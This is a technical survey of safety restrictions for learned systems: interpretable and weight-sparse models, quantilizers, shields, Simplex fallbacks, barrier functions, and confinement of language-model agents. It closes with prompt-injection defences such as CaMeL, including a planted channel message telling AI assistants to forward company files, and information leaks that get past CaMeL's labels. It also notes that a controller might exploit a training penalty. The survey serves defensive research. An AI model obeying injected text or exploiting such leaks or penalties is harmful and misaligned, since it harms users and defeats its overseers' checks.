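The lender can plot each curve and see how many points an applicant loses for a third missed payment. A rule list is a chain of conditions, such as "if the applicant missed more than two payments last year, refuse; otherwise, if income exceeds four times the repayment, approve; otherwise, refer to a loan officer".

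The additive form guarantees that each input has the same effect whatever the values of the others. This makes some worst-case questions easy to answer. If the inputs can vary independently, the lender can find the lowest possible score by adding the constant to the lowest point of every curve. For a ReLU network, the same search is NP-complete. This method stops working if the model also has terms for pairs of inputs, because the values that minimise one term may not minimise another.

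*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that criminal justice and healthcare should use interpretable models instead of black boxes with explanations attached. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model. If it always matches the black box, the black box is unnecessary. Otherwise, it is sometimes wrong about what the black box does. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes Rudin's proposed rule that nobody may deploy a black box for decisions that deeply affect people's lives without proving that no interpretable model has similar accuracy. This standard is hard to meet because failing to find an accurate interpretable model does not prove that none exists.

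How much accuracy the rule would sacrifice depends on the gap between interpretable and black-box models. *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026) compares six methods on 40 datasets by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. The explainable boosting machine (EBM), an additive model that builds its curves from many small decision trees, averaged 0.9188. Two leading black-box methods, LightGBM and XGBoost, averaged 0.9174 and 0.9168. The EBM led because of its results on 16 synthetic datasets. On the 24 real ones, the averages imply that LightGBM was ahead by about 0.001, a difference hardly any lender would notice. The paper also introduces two models that are more compact. They trailed by 0.006 to 0.014, so using a model short enough to take in at a glance sacrifices somewhat more accuracy.

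Other readable models can do much worse. *XNNTab* (2025) reports F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and here give every class equal weight, on seven datasets. Logistic regression, which gives each input a straight line instead of a curve, came close to XGBoost on some of them (0.701 against 0.716 on one) but scored far lower on others (0.358 against 0.974 on one). A decision tree scored 0.932 on that last dataset. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, did best at predicting numbers, but no method was consistently best at predicting classes. Rudin seems largely right that, for tables, a readable model often predicts nearly as well as an opaque one, but a developer has to try several kinds.

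In text and images, unlike in tables, individual inputs have no fixed meaning. A column for missed payments means the same thing in every row, but the top left pixel may show part of a cat in one photograph and part of a curtain in the next. Words also change one another's meaning. Suppose an additive model scores film reviews by adding a number for each word, with "good" at +1 and "bad" at −1. The word "not" would have to score below −1 to make "not good" negative and above +1 to make "not bad" positive. No additive model of single words can get both phrases right. Rudin gives an example from computer vision, but the model must first learn its own features from the pixels.

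### Transformers with most weights set to zero

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make language models easier to understand by removing most of the connections inside them. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

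They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways to continue a piece of code. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while the rest of the network was held at its average activity. At any level of task performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller in a sparse model than in an ordinary one that predicted code equally well.

The team traced three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. One circuit determines whether a string of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer produces two signals. The first is active at any opening quotation mark, and the second is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes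 and 9 connections.

The second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested. It averages a signal for open brackets over all the preceding text, which led to the prediction that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The complete model did fail in this way, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The third circuit, which tracks the type of a variable, is only partly explained.

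Making a model of fixed size sparser made it worse at predicting code. Increasing its size while keeping the number of non-zero weights constant improved both prediction and readability. However, Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as ordinary models of comparable ability. They think such models are unlikely ever to match the most capable systems. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, and a November 2026 review, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, still lists this as a challenge. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) uses a sparse model with 416 million weights, but at most 90 percent of them are zero.

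Drori's replication, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), casts doubt on whether the circuits are faithful to the model. Sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, with a weaker result on a third. But the search also found a circuit of about 30 nodes for a nonsense task, following a male name with "is" and a female name with "when". The circuit succeeded more than 95 percent of the time, although the model had no reason to learn this rule.

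In another test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first of two people in a sentence. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two people had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the pronoun opposite to the gender of the second name. When both people had the same gender, the full model was right 81 percent of the time, but many of the circuits were almost always wrong. These circuits were short and readable but described something the model does not do. Drori attributes the failure to the search method and draws no conclusion about sparse training itself.

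Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, examine individual weights rather than circuits. They set a weight to zero, record where the model's predictions change, and ask a language model to write a short program that describes those places. The description counts only if it also works on new text. By their strictest measure, 15 percent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's sparse model and 9.6 percent in a second sparse model had a reliable description, compared with 1.5 and 0.4 percent in two ordinary models. The sparse models did much better, but at least 85 percent of their non-zero weights still lacked a reliable description.

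Another approach limits how many neurons are active at once. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, trained a five-layer model on children's stories in which at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer's feed-forward part can be active for any token. A language model wrote a description of each sampled neuron and used it to predict which new passages would activate that neuron. Its predictions were right 87 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction error and 50 percent for guessing. Cutting the number of active neurons from 64 to 8 required a layer only about 2.3 times as wide to keep the prediction error constant. But children's stories are an easy subject, and nobody knows whether the same ratio holds for a large general model.

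### Sampling from a trusted distribution

Quantilization restricts how a system chooses among actions. It responds to the concern that a system that always picks the highest-scoring action will find actions that score well only because the scoring rule overlooks some harm. Jessica Taylor proposed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which introduced it in a short announcement, *New paper* (2015).

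A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution over actions, such as the insulin plans that experienced clinicians would write for a patient, each weighted by how often they would write it. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one of those at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

Write γ(a) for the probability of plan *a* under the trusted distribution, and c(a) for its harm, which is never negative. Keeping only a fraction *q* of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining plan by 1/q and reduces the others to zero. (A plan on the borderline keeps part of its weight.) So the quantilizer picks any plan with probability P(a) ≤ γ(a)/q. Multiplying by c(a) and adding over all plans gives

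expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of the trusted distribution.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 clinicians' plans is dangerous in a way that the score misses. With *q* = 0.1, the quantilizer picks a dangerous plan at most 1 time in 100. It reaches that limit if every dangerous plan is in the top tenth by score. If the dangerous plans are spread evenly, the rate stays at 1 in 1,000. With *q* = 0.001, the bound rises to 100 percent, so it guarantees nothing.

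The bound holds for any harm, including kinds that nobody thought of, and for any scoring rule, however bad. No other method with the same protection achieves a higher expected score. To protect against every possible harm, a method must keep each plan's probability at or below γ(*a*)/*q*. Within that limit, it maximizes the expected score by giving each plan the highest probability allowed, starting with the top-ranked plan, until the probabilities add up to 1. A quantilizer does this. It rarely picks the very best plan, however. With *q* = 0.1, its average pick ranks at the 95th percentile of the clinicians' plans.

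The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The trusted distribution must be safe, and the hospital must know how safe. To bound a quantilizer's rate of fatal plans at 1 in 100,000 with *q* = 0.1, the hospital must show that the clinicians' rate is below 1 in a million. By the earlier arithmetic for failure rates, that takes about three million plans without a death. If the system samples from a learned imitation of the clinicians, the factor of ten applies to the imitation's harm, which may be greater than theirs. A plan must also be equally harmful whether a clinician or the system picks it. This assumption fails if nurses double-check an odd plan from a junior doctor but trust the same plan from the system.

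Repeated choices weaken the bound further. Suppose a patient is harmed only by three particular doses in a row, and clinicians would choose each one independently once in 1,000 times. They would give all three once in a billion times. A quantilizer that picks each dose separately with *q* = 0.1 could choose each one once in 100 times and all three once in a million times, which raises the factor from 10 to 1,000. Over the 864 decisions that a pump makes in three days, the factor could reach 10^864, making the bound meaningless. Choosing one complete three-day plan at the start keeps the factor at 10, but requires a trusted distribution over complete plans. In its announcement, MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and also when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

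### Guaranteed, or only easier to inspect

A property guaranteed by a model's design holds even if the training data is scrambled, while other properties have to be looked for. A monotone network trained on random credit histories gives useless scores, but they still never fall when an applicant has been making payments for longer. The output of a network with *L* = 1 still changes no faster than its input, although its margins would probably be too small for useful certificates. The expected harm from a quantilizer with a random scoring rule is still at most 1/*q* times the expected harm from the clinicians.

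A weight-sparse transformer trained on scrambled code would have just as many zeros as before, but nothing in the design ensures that its remaining connections would be understandable. Researchers therefore have to establish readability separately for each trained model, including after retraining. Reading a model's connections revealed the bracket-counting fault, which ordinary tests might have missed, but it can't rule out faults in the parts that nobody has traced.

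An additive model guarantees that inputs don't interact, but the shape of each curve depends on the data. An EBM trained on a small or biased sample might award points for a missed payment, and the lender would find out only by looking at the graph. If the model has only a few dozen curves, someone can look at all of them, which amounts to a complete check of that version of the model. The lender could also force the curve for missed payments to slope downward during training, so that additional missed payments never raise the score, even if nobody looks at the graph.

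## Shields and fallback controllers in simulation and control experiments

Engineers can also leave a learned controller itself unrestricted and place a small trusted component between it and the machine. This is an action restriction, and, as with the judge that filters a model's outputs, the proof doesn't depend on how the controller works. Most of this research concerns reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. Such software normally learns that an action is dangerous by trying it, so the trusted component is useful both during and after training.

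### Computing a shield

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, adapted shields from earlier work on ordinary control software. Their method can be worked by hand for a robot on a small grid:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | floor | floor | hot plate |
| **B** | floor | belt | belt | pit |

At each step the robot can stay where it is or move one cell up, down, left or right. A move into the outer wall leaves it in place. The conveyor belt runs some of the time, and when it does, it carries the robot one cell to the right whatever action the robot chose. The robot must never enter the pit or spend more than two steps in a row on the hot plate.

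The designer first writes these rules as an automaton. It counts the robot's consecutive steps on the hot plate (0, 1 or 2) and moves to a "violated" state if the count reaches 3 or the robot enters the pit. The designer also needs an abstract world model, which lists what may happen after each action. The model doesn't need probabilities, so here it allows the belt to be running or stopped at any step.

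A computer then finds the states from which the robot can stay safe forever, whatever the belt does. It starts with every state that breaks no rule and removes those from which a violation may be unavoidable. It removes cell B3 first, because the belt may carry the robot from there into the pit. It then removes B2, because the belt may carry the robot from there to B3. The robot can stay safe from all the remaining cells, so the search stops.

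The shield allows an action only if every possible result is one of the remaining states. It therefore blocks "down" in A2, A3 and A4, and "right" in B1. After two steps on the hot plate, it allows only "left". If the controller chooses "down" in A2, the shield substitutes a permitted action, such as staying put. Another version gives the controller a list of permitted actions before it chooses. A checker that looked only one step ahead would let the robot move from A2 to B2, where nothing is wrong yet, and the belt could then carry it into the pit.

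Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield interferes as little as possible. It blocks an action only if some behaviour the world model allows could then make a violation unavoidable.

One of the paper's examples is a tank that holds 100 litres. Water flows in at up to 2 litres a second when a valve is open and flows out at up to 1 litre a second. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres. The combined automaton and world model had 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

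Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields in two grid worlds, a driving simulation and the Atari submarine game *Seaquest*. Computing the grid and driving shields took two seconds or less. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, whereas the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In *Seaquest*, the shield enforced rules about oxygen and surfacing without changing the controller's performance. In the larger grid world, the robot learned a suboptimal route when it could propose only one action at a time to the shield. It found the best route when it could submit three ranked actions and the shield took the first safe one.

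A shield has to stay in place after training, because the controller may never have learned to avoid the actions that the shield replaced.

### Fallback controllers and braking distance

The Simplex design pairs an untrusted controller with a simpler fallback that engineers have verified. A switching rule gives control to the fallback before it is too late for the fallback to keep the system safe. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares the design to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, and identifies the switching rule as the main challenge.

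Suppose a learned controller is driving at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, and the fallback can brake at 5 m/s². The car needs

v²/(2 × 5) = 400/10 = 40 metres

to stop. If half a second passes between the decision to switch and the start of braking, the car covers another 10 metres, so the rule must switch at 50 metres or more. Even this is too late if the learned controller might accelerate during that half second. At 2 m/s², the car would reach 21 m/s and cover 10.25 metres before braking, then need 44.1 metres to stop, for a total of about 54.4 metres.

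*A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the general method for deciding when to switch to the fallback controller. Engineers find the recoverable states, from which the fallback can keep the system safe, and shrink this set by a margin based on how fast the state can change in one time step. The system switches to the fallback as soon as it leaves the smaller set.

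In the braking example, the fallback only has to stop the car, while the learned controller handles everything else. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same division of work for machines run by large general-purpose models. The model can suggest any action, but it controls the machine only while the monitor allows it.

In the traditional Simplex architecture, the fallback keeps control permanently once it has taken over, so the better controller goes unused even after a brief danger has passed. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, added a rule for handing control back and retrained the neural controller after it had proposed a potentially unsafe action. They applied the design to a rover crossing a field of obstacles and to an artificial pancreas.

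*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) dropped the requirement to verify the fallback controller in advance. The architecture checks safety while the system runs, so the fallback can be a neural network. In one case study, neural networks controlled groups of F-16 aircraft and sometimes issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

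### Control barrier functions

A switching rule acts suddenly, while a control barrier function limits the controller more and more as danger approaches. The designer chooses a function h(x) of the system's state x that is negative in every unsafe state. The controller must then keep

dh/dt ≥ −α·h(x),

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant. This means that h can shrink only in proportion to how much of it is left. If h starts at 20 and α is 1 per second, h is at least 7.4 after one second and 1.0 after three, and it never reaches zero.

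For the braking car, let d be the distance to the obstacle and define

h = d − v²/10.

This is the distance that would be left over if the car braked fully now. If *a* is the car's acceleration, then dh/dt = −v − v·a/5, and the condition becomes

a ≤ 5(α·h/v − 1).

At 20 m/s with α = 1, the limits are:

| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest permitted acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 100 m | 60 m | 10 m/s² (no limit in practice) |
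| 60 m | 20 m | 0 (hold speed) |
| 50 m | 10 m | −2.5 m/s² (brake at half strength) |
| 40 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² (brake fully) |

A larger α delays the intervention. With α = 2, the car could still hold its speed at 50 metres.

This works only if the machine can always satisfy the condition. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard theorem that if every state where h is at least zero has an available action that meets the condition, the system can stay within those states forever. If the brakes could manage only 4 m/s², this h would not qualify, because the condition requires 5 m/s² at 40 metres. The mathematics also assumes continuous control, so a computer that updates its commands ten times a second needs an extra margin.

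Engineers have used barrier functions for cruise control, robot arms and satellites. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) covers car safety systems and a robot that has to walk across stepping stones.

### What the protection costs

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compared ways of correcting or preventing unsafe actions. The trusted component can replace an unsafe action with a random safe action or with the fallback's action. It can also substitute the nearest safe action, which is how barrier functions usually work, or let the controller choose only among safe actions. The researchers used the same set of safe states for every method and trained five learning algorithms ten times each on two simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum and holding a small drone steady against disturbances.

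The table gives results for the drone over 30 test flights. Rewards closer to zero are better, and the percentages are the share of steps in which the protection changed the action. During training, these controllers were not penalized when the protection corrected them.

| Learning algorithm | Unprotected reward | Unprotected violation rate | Random safe action | Fallback action | Nearest safe action |
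|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, any action in a range | −0.86 | 0.94 | −0.39 (23%) | −0.27 (27%) | −0.31 (47%) |
| PPO, fixed list of actions | −0.11 | 0.00 | −0.13 (2%) | −0.34 (41%) | −0.34 (46%) |
| TD3 | −0.90 | 0.95 | −0.19 (12%) | −0.26 (5%) | −0.25 (26%) |
| SAC | −0.88 | 0.96 | −0.15 (5%) | −0.21 (17%) | −0.20 (52%) |

Every protected controller had a violation rate of zero. In three of the table's four rows, protection also greatly increased the reward. The PPO controller with a fixed list of actions best shows how much reward is lost to protection, because it committed no violations in the test flights even when unprotected. Random replacement lowered its reward by 0.02, while the other two methods lowered it by 0.23. Results varied between runs, so small differences in the table mean little.

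Some of this loss is avoidable. When Krasowski and colleagues subtracted a small penalty during training each time the fallback stepped in, the fixed-list controller's reward rose from −0.34 to −0.19, and interventions fell from 41 to 1 percent of steps. Training with this penalty gave the best average results for both replacement and projection to the nearest safe action. Krasowski and colleagues warn that a controller may learn to exploit such a penalty in other tasks.

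*Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux, 2025) improves how a shield chooses a replacement for an unsafe action. Random replacements and fixed fallbacks ignore the effect on the rest of the task, so this shield simulates several safe continuations and uses the results to guide its choice. In grid worlds, looking a few steps ahead could be enough to find the best path.

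Computing time depends mainly on how many variables describe the system's state. According to Krasowski and colleagues, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a thorough method for finding the safe states, becomes infeasible with more than four variables. Dividing each variable into 100 steps gives 100 million combinations for four variables and a trillion for six. Their drone has six, so they used a method that represents the safe states as a geometric shape. Part of that calculation also requires too much computation for larger systems.

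### Learned certificates

The barrier function for the braking car comes from a school physics formula. For a machine with complicated motion, engineers may be unable to find one by hand, so researchers train a neural network to act as h. They call the network a certificate because proving it valid also proves that the machine can stay safe.

Training produces only a candidate h, so a verifier must still show that h is negative in every unsafe state and that, wherever h is at least zero, some action meets the barrier condition. This is harder than bounding a network's output, because the condition also depends on how fast that output changes as the machine moves. Vertovec and colleagues call this check the main computational bottleneck. They extended the straight-line bounds used for ordinary networks to cover these rates of change, again splitting the region where the bounds are too loose.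 Their tool verified larger networks than earlier tools based on general-purpose logic solvers.

When such a verifier fails to approve a certificate, the designer doesn't know whether to retrain the network or run the verifier for longer. *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (2025) avoids this ambiguity for ReLU networks by using a condition that holds exactly when the certificate is valid, so its algorithm can also prove that a certificate is invalid.

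*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) combines training and verification. Its method measures a network's errors over whole regions, instead of at individual points as in ordinary training, and uses bounds that never underestimate an error. If the total error reaches zero, the certificate is valid and needs no separate verification.

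Some systems have a structure that greatly reduces the computation needed for the check. In the water tank example, a fuller tank stays at least as full as an emptier one under the same flows. If a tank that starts at 93 litres can't overflow in three seconds, neither can one that starts lower, so a single check covers all those levels. *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) applies this idea to systems with many variables. It trains certificates that are consistent with this ordering, which reduces verification to a finite number of checks at the boundary of the safe region.

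### When the world model is wrong

Suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s² instead of 5. If the fallback starts braking 40 metres from the obstacle, the car hits it at √(400 − 2 × 4 × 40) = 8.9 m/s, or about 32 km/h. Alshiekh and colleagues' method counts any behaviour outside the world model as a win for the shield, so the proof does not cover this case.

Designers often have to estimate the model from data. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) uses a range for each probability in the model instead of a single estimate. The shield uses the worst values within these ranges. It starts with a budget for the probability of breaking the rule and tracks how much remains. If the budget is 5 percent and an action has a worst-case failure probability of 2 percent, the remaining steps may have a failure probability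 of at most about 3.1 percent, because 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.031 is roughly 0.05.

With few observations, the ranges are very wide. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions between states, the designer wants 95 percent confidence in all the ranges together, and one dangerous transition has never occurred. After 10 trials of the action that might cause it, its probability could still be as high as 65 percent. This upper limit falls to about 10 percent after 100 trials and about 0.05 percent after 20,000. No number of trials can show that the transition is impossible, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues assume that the designer knows either which transitions can occur or the smallest probability any of them can have.

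The experiments covered six simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. Shields built as if the estimated probabilities were exact often missed the required safety level at small and moderate sample sizes, even when they earned high rewards. The cautious shields, which allowed for a range of possible probabilities, met it whenever the method could build one. For one version of the game *Pacman*, small samples left the ranges so wide that no shield could meet the requirement. With more data, rewards under the cautious shields approached those under a shield built from the true probabilities.

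The guarantee is statistical. With 95 percent confidence in the data, the rule holds with at least the required probability, which was only 50 percent in two of the tasks. Each test result comes from 15 episodes, averaged over three training runs, so the guarantee rests mostly on the proof.

Other methods update the model during operation. Brorholt et al. (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, re-estimate the model and adapt the shield as training produces more data. Pan, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Barriers*, study drones that encounter wind or carry an unexpected load. Their barrier function learns the disturbance in flight and becomes more conservative when its estimate is uncertain. The safety guarantee is probabilistic and assumes that the disturbance doesn't change too abruptly.

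Some researchers replace the world model with a learned estimate of risk. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability that a whole sequence of actions will end safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than judging each step separately, with similar task performance. But a learned estimate can be wrong in situations that were rare in training. *ProSh* (2025), which uses a similar approach, acknowledges that its formal guarantee depends on the accuracy of the learned estimate. That estimate is likely to be least accurate early in training, when protection matters most.

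A tool can also generate the model from a simulator. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) does this for grid worlds with a single command, and the user doesn't have to write or inspect the model. The shield's reliability then depends on how closely the simulator matches the place where the robot will work.

### When the system misreads its state

A shield can also fail when it lacks accurate information about the machine's position. In the *Seaquest* test, the controller received only the screen image, but the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the game's memory. A real vehicle has to estimate its position from cameras and other sensors. Krasowski and colleagues point out that a provably safe vehicle therefore needs a verified perception system, whose errors stay within known limits.

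In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) study systems that move in a known way but rely on a neural network to recognise their state. One of their four test cases is an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centreline of a taxiway. Scarbro and Mangal use labelled examples to calculate a range for each of the network's error rates. The shield then calculates every set of probabilities for the aircraft's position that is consistent with the network's outputs so far.

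Suppose steering left is unsafe only if the aircraft is already near the left edge, and the shield must be at least 90 percent confident that a turn is safe before allowing it. If the best estimate puts the chance of being near that edge at 8 percent, a shield that uses only this estimate allows the turn. Scarbro and Mangal's shield blocks the turn if the data are also consistent with a chance of 15 percent.

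An older kind of shield ignores these probabilities and protects against every position the aircraft could be in. This is sound, but if the network occasionally confuses left with right, the shield may block both turns. Scarbro and Mangal found this kind of shield too cautious to use in some problems.

The proposed method improved safety over existing ones, but the version with a proven guarantee was too slow for the largest models. A faster version that samples possible positions could handle larger models but lacks that guarantee. The guarantee also depends on the network's error rates in service staying within the measured ranges, which they may not if snow covers the markings.

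### When no safe action is left, or too few are

The proof for a shield assumes that the system starts in a state from which it can stay safe. If someone puts the grid robot on B3, the shield has no safe action to offer. A gust stronger than any in the world model can also leave a drone with no safe action.

Krasowski and colleagues found that moving an unsafe action to the nearest safe one tends to leave the system at the edge of the safe region, where few safe actions remain for the next step. After several unsafe proposals in a row, the set of safe actions can become so small that rounding errors may make the search for the nearest one fail, even though it exists. They suggest moving the action some distance inside the safe region, and using a fallback controller or an earlier solution when the search fails.

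Another protection is to approve an action only if the system has an emergency plan to follow it, meaning a known sequence of further actions that would bring the system to a safe stop. If this check fails, the system rejects the new action and carries out the rest of the last approved plan. As long as the world model is accurate, the system always has a safe action available.

Shields can also be too cautious. If a car's world model allows any pedestrian to step into the road at any moment, the shield must keep a car travelling at 20 m/s at least 40 metres from every pedestrian, and the car would hardly move in a city. Krasowski and colleagues warn that an overly strict shield could leave a vehicle standing at the roadside forever.

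More data can narrow the worst case, and a probability threshold lets the designer accept a small, stated risk. Designers of self-driving cars often change the specification instead. Under "legal safety", the car must never cause a collision, but an unavoidable collision caused by someone else doesn't count as a violation. This lets the car drive at normal speed past people on the pavement, but the proof no longer covers one of them stepping into the road.

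## Language-model agents confined by fixed plans, types and permissions

A shield for a car needs a model of how cars move, whereas a language-model agent that sends emails or edits customer records acts only through other software, which can block any request. Deciding which requests to block is hard. An email to a colleague may be harmless or a serious leak depending on its contents, and a payment request looks the same whether the idea came from the user or from a stranger's message that the agent read. Some designers therefore leave the model unrestricted and build a structure around it, a form of action restriction, whose limits hold whatever the model writes.

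### Limits on the form of an output

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. In constrained decoding, software sets the probability to zero for each token that could not continue a valid output, then picks from the rest. The developer defines the valid outputs with a grammar or a fixed list of labels. Suppose a shop lets an agent request refunds on a form with two fields: an eight-digit order number and an amount up to 100 euros. After the eighth digit, the software allows only the end of the field. No finished output can break the form, whatever a customer wrote to the agent. (A cap on tokens can still cut an output short, so the shop's software has to reject incomplete forms.)

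The grammar accepts every eight-digit number, so the model can still output a wrong one, such as another customer's order number or one it made up.

A strict format could also make the model reason worse. Written-out reasoning gives a transformer more consecutive steps of computation, and a form whose first field is the answer removes those steps. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam et al., 2024) found that several models scored lower on reasoning tasks when they had to answer in a fixed format, and that stricter formats generally lowered scores more. On some classification tasks, a fixed format helped. Developers at dottxt, a company that makes constrained-decoding software, replied that the prompts had differed between the two conditions. When they reran some of the tasks with better-matched prompts, the constrained answers were slightly more accurate. The company has an interest in that result.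 The dispute matters less in practice because a developer can let the model reason in free text first and constrain only the final form, which is the only part that takes effect.

Constrained decoding can also enforce the order of actions. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 38 studies, describes Agent-C, a system that enforces rules such as "verify the customer's identity before opening the account". While the model is writing, a logic solver rules out any action that would break the required order. In tests on shop and airline tasks, the share of GPT-5's behaviour that followed the rules rose from 83.7 to 100 percent. Its task score also rose, from 66.1 to 70.6 percent, because the model had to find a permitted action instead of running into a refusal.

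### An office task under CaMeL

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in text that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. In an ordinary agent, one model reads everything and chooses every action, so any text it reads can influence any later action. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates reading this text from choosing actions.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give a small example of such a task. A user asks the agent to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him that a meeting is at three. A planning model sees only this request, and writes a short program:

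messages = read the "general" channel

address = find Bob's email address in messages

send "Meeting at 3pm" to address

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program line by line. For the second line, it calls another model, which reads the channel but has no tools. This model can return only a value of the type the plan specifies, here an email address, and the interpreter stores that value without showing it to the planner.

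If someone posts a message in the channel telling AI assistants to forward the company's files, the message may fully control the reading model's output, but that model can't forward anything, and the plan has no step that does. This limit holds whatever the reading model writes, as long as the user's own request is honest and the interpreter runs the plan as written.

An attacker could still post a false address for Bob. The plan would run as written and send the message to the wrong person. To prevent this, CaMeL labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Anything computed from a labelled value inherits its label, so the address carries the label of the channel it came from. Before each action, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the action and the labels of its inputs, then allows or refuses the action. A policy that requires trusted recipients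 would stop this message.

It would also stop the message if the address were correct, because the labels record where the address came from, and that channel is untrusted. To complete the task, the agent would need to get Bob's address from the user or from a source the company trusts, such as its staff directory.

### What is proved about such systems

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, point out that CaMeL has no theorem showing that its labels catch every flow of information, and describe flows they miss. CaMeL marks a variable as secret when the plan changes it inside a branch that depends on a secret. If the plan skips that branch, the variable keeps its old value and gets no mark, even though the unchanged value reveals that the branch was skipped. J. S. Fenton described this kind of leak in 1974. The loop that retries failed plans also runs outside the labelled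 part of the system, so whether a policy blocked an attempt can reveal one bit of a secret, and repeated attempts can reveal the rest. Exploiting either leak takes an unusual plan, and the planner doesn't read untrusted text directly, so the leaks probably matter most when the planning model is faulty or hostile.

Garby and colleagues built a small programming language in which every value has a label and every operation passes labels on. They proved that every program in the language, including those a language model writes during a run, has a property called noninterference. Roughly, this means that if two runs differ only in their secret inputs, their public outputs have the same probabilities. The one exception is that a secret may affect whether a run finishes. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified the proof, which covers the same interpreter that calls the model.

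This is a formal guarantee about where information can flow. It assumes that the developer has labelled every source correctly and put a check in front of every sensitive tool. The theorem doesn't cover whether the agent does the task well.

A useful agent sometimes has to act on untrusted text, for instance when a user asks it to pay a bill stored in a file. The language therefore includes a command, called endorsement, that marks untrusted data as acceptable for such an action. Randori, the agent that Garby and colleagues built, decides what to endorse when it writes its plan, before any untrusted text can influence it. Even with endorsements, the theorem guarantees that secrets do not leak, but it no longer guarantees that untrusted data cannot trigger a sensitive action, because endorsement is meant to allow that.

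### Tasks completed and attacks stopped

AgentDojo is a benchmark in which agents use simulated office, chat, travel and banking tools while attackers plant instructions in the data. Garby and colleagues ran CaMeL and Randori on the banking part, which has 16 tasks and nine attacks, and repeated each combination three times. Some attacked runs of CaMeL did not finish, so its totals are lower.

| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Successful attacks |
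|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 0 of 357 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 2 of 432 |
| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 0 of 432 |
| Randori, no endorsements | MiMo-v2.5 | 26 of 48 | 0 of 432 |

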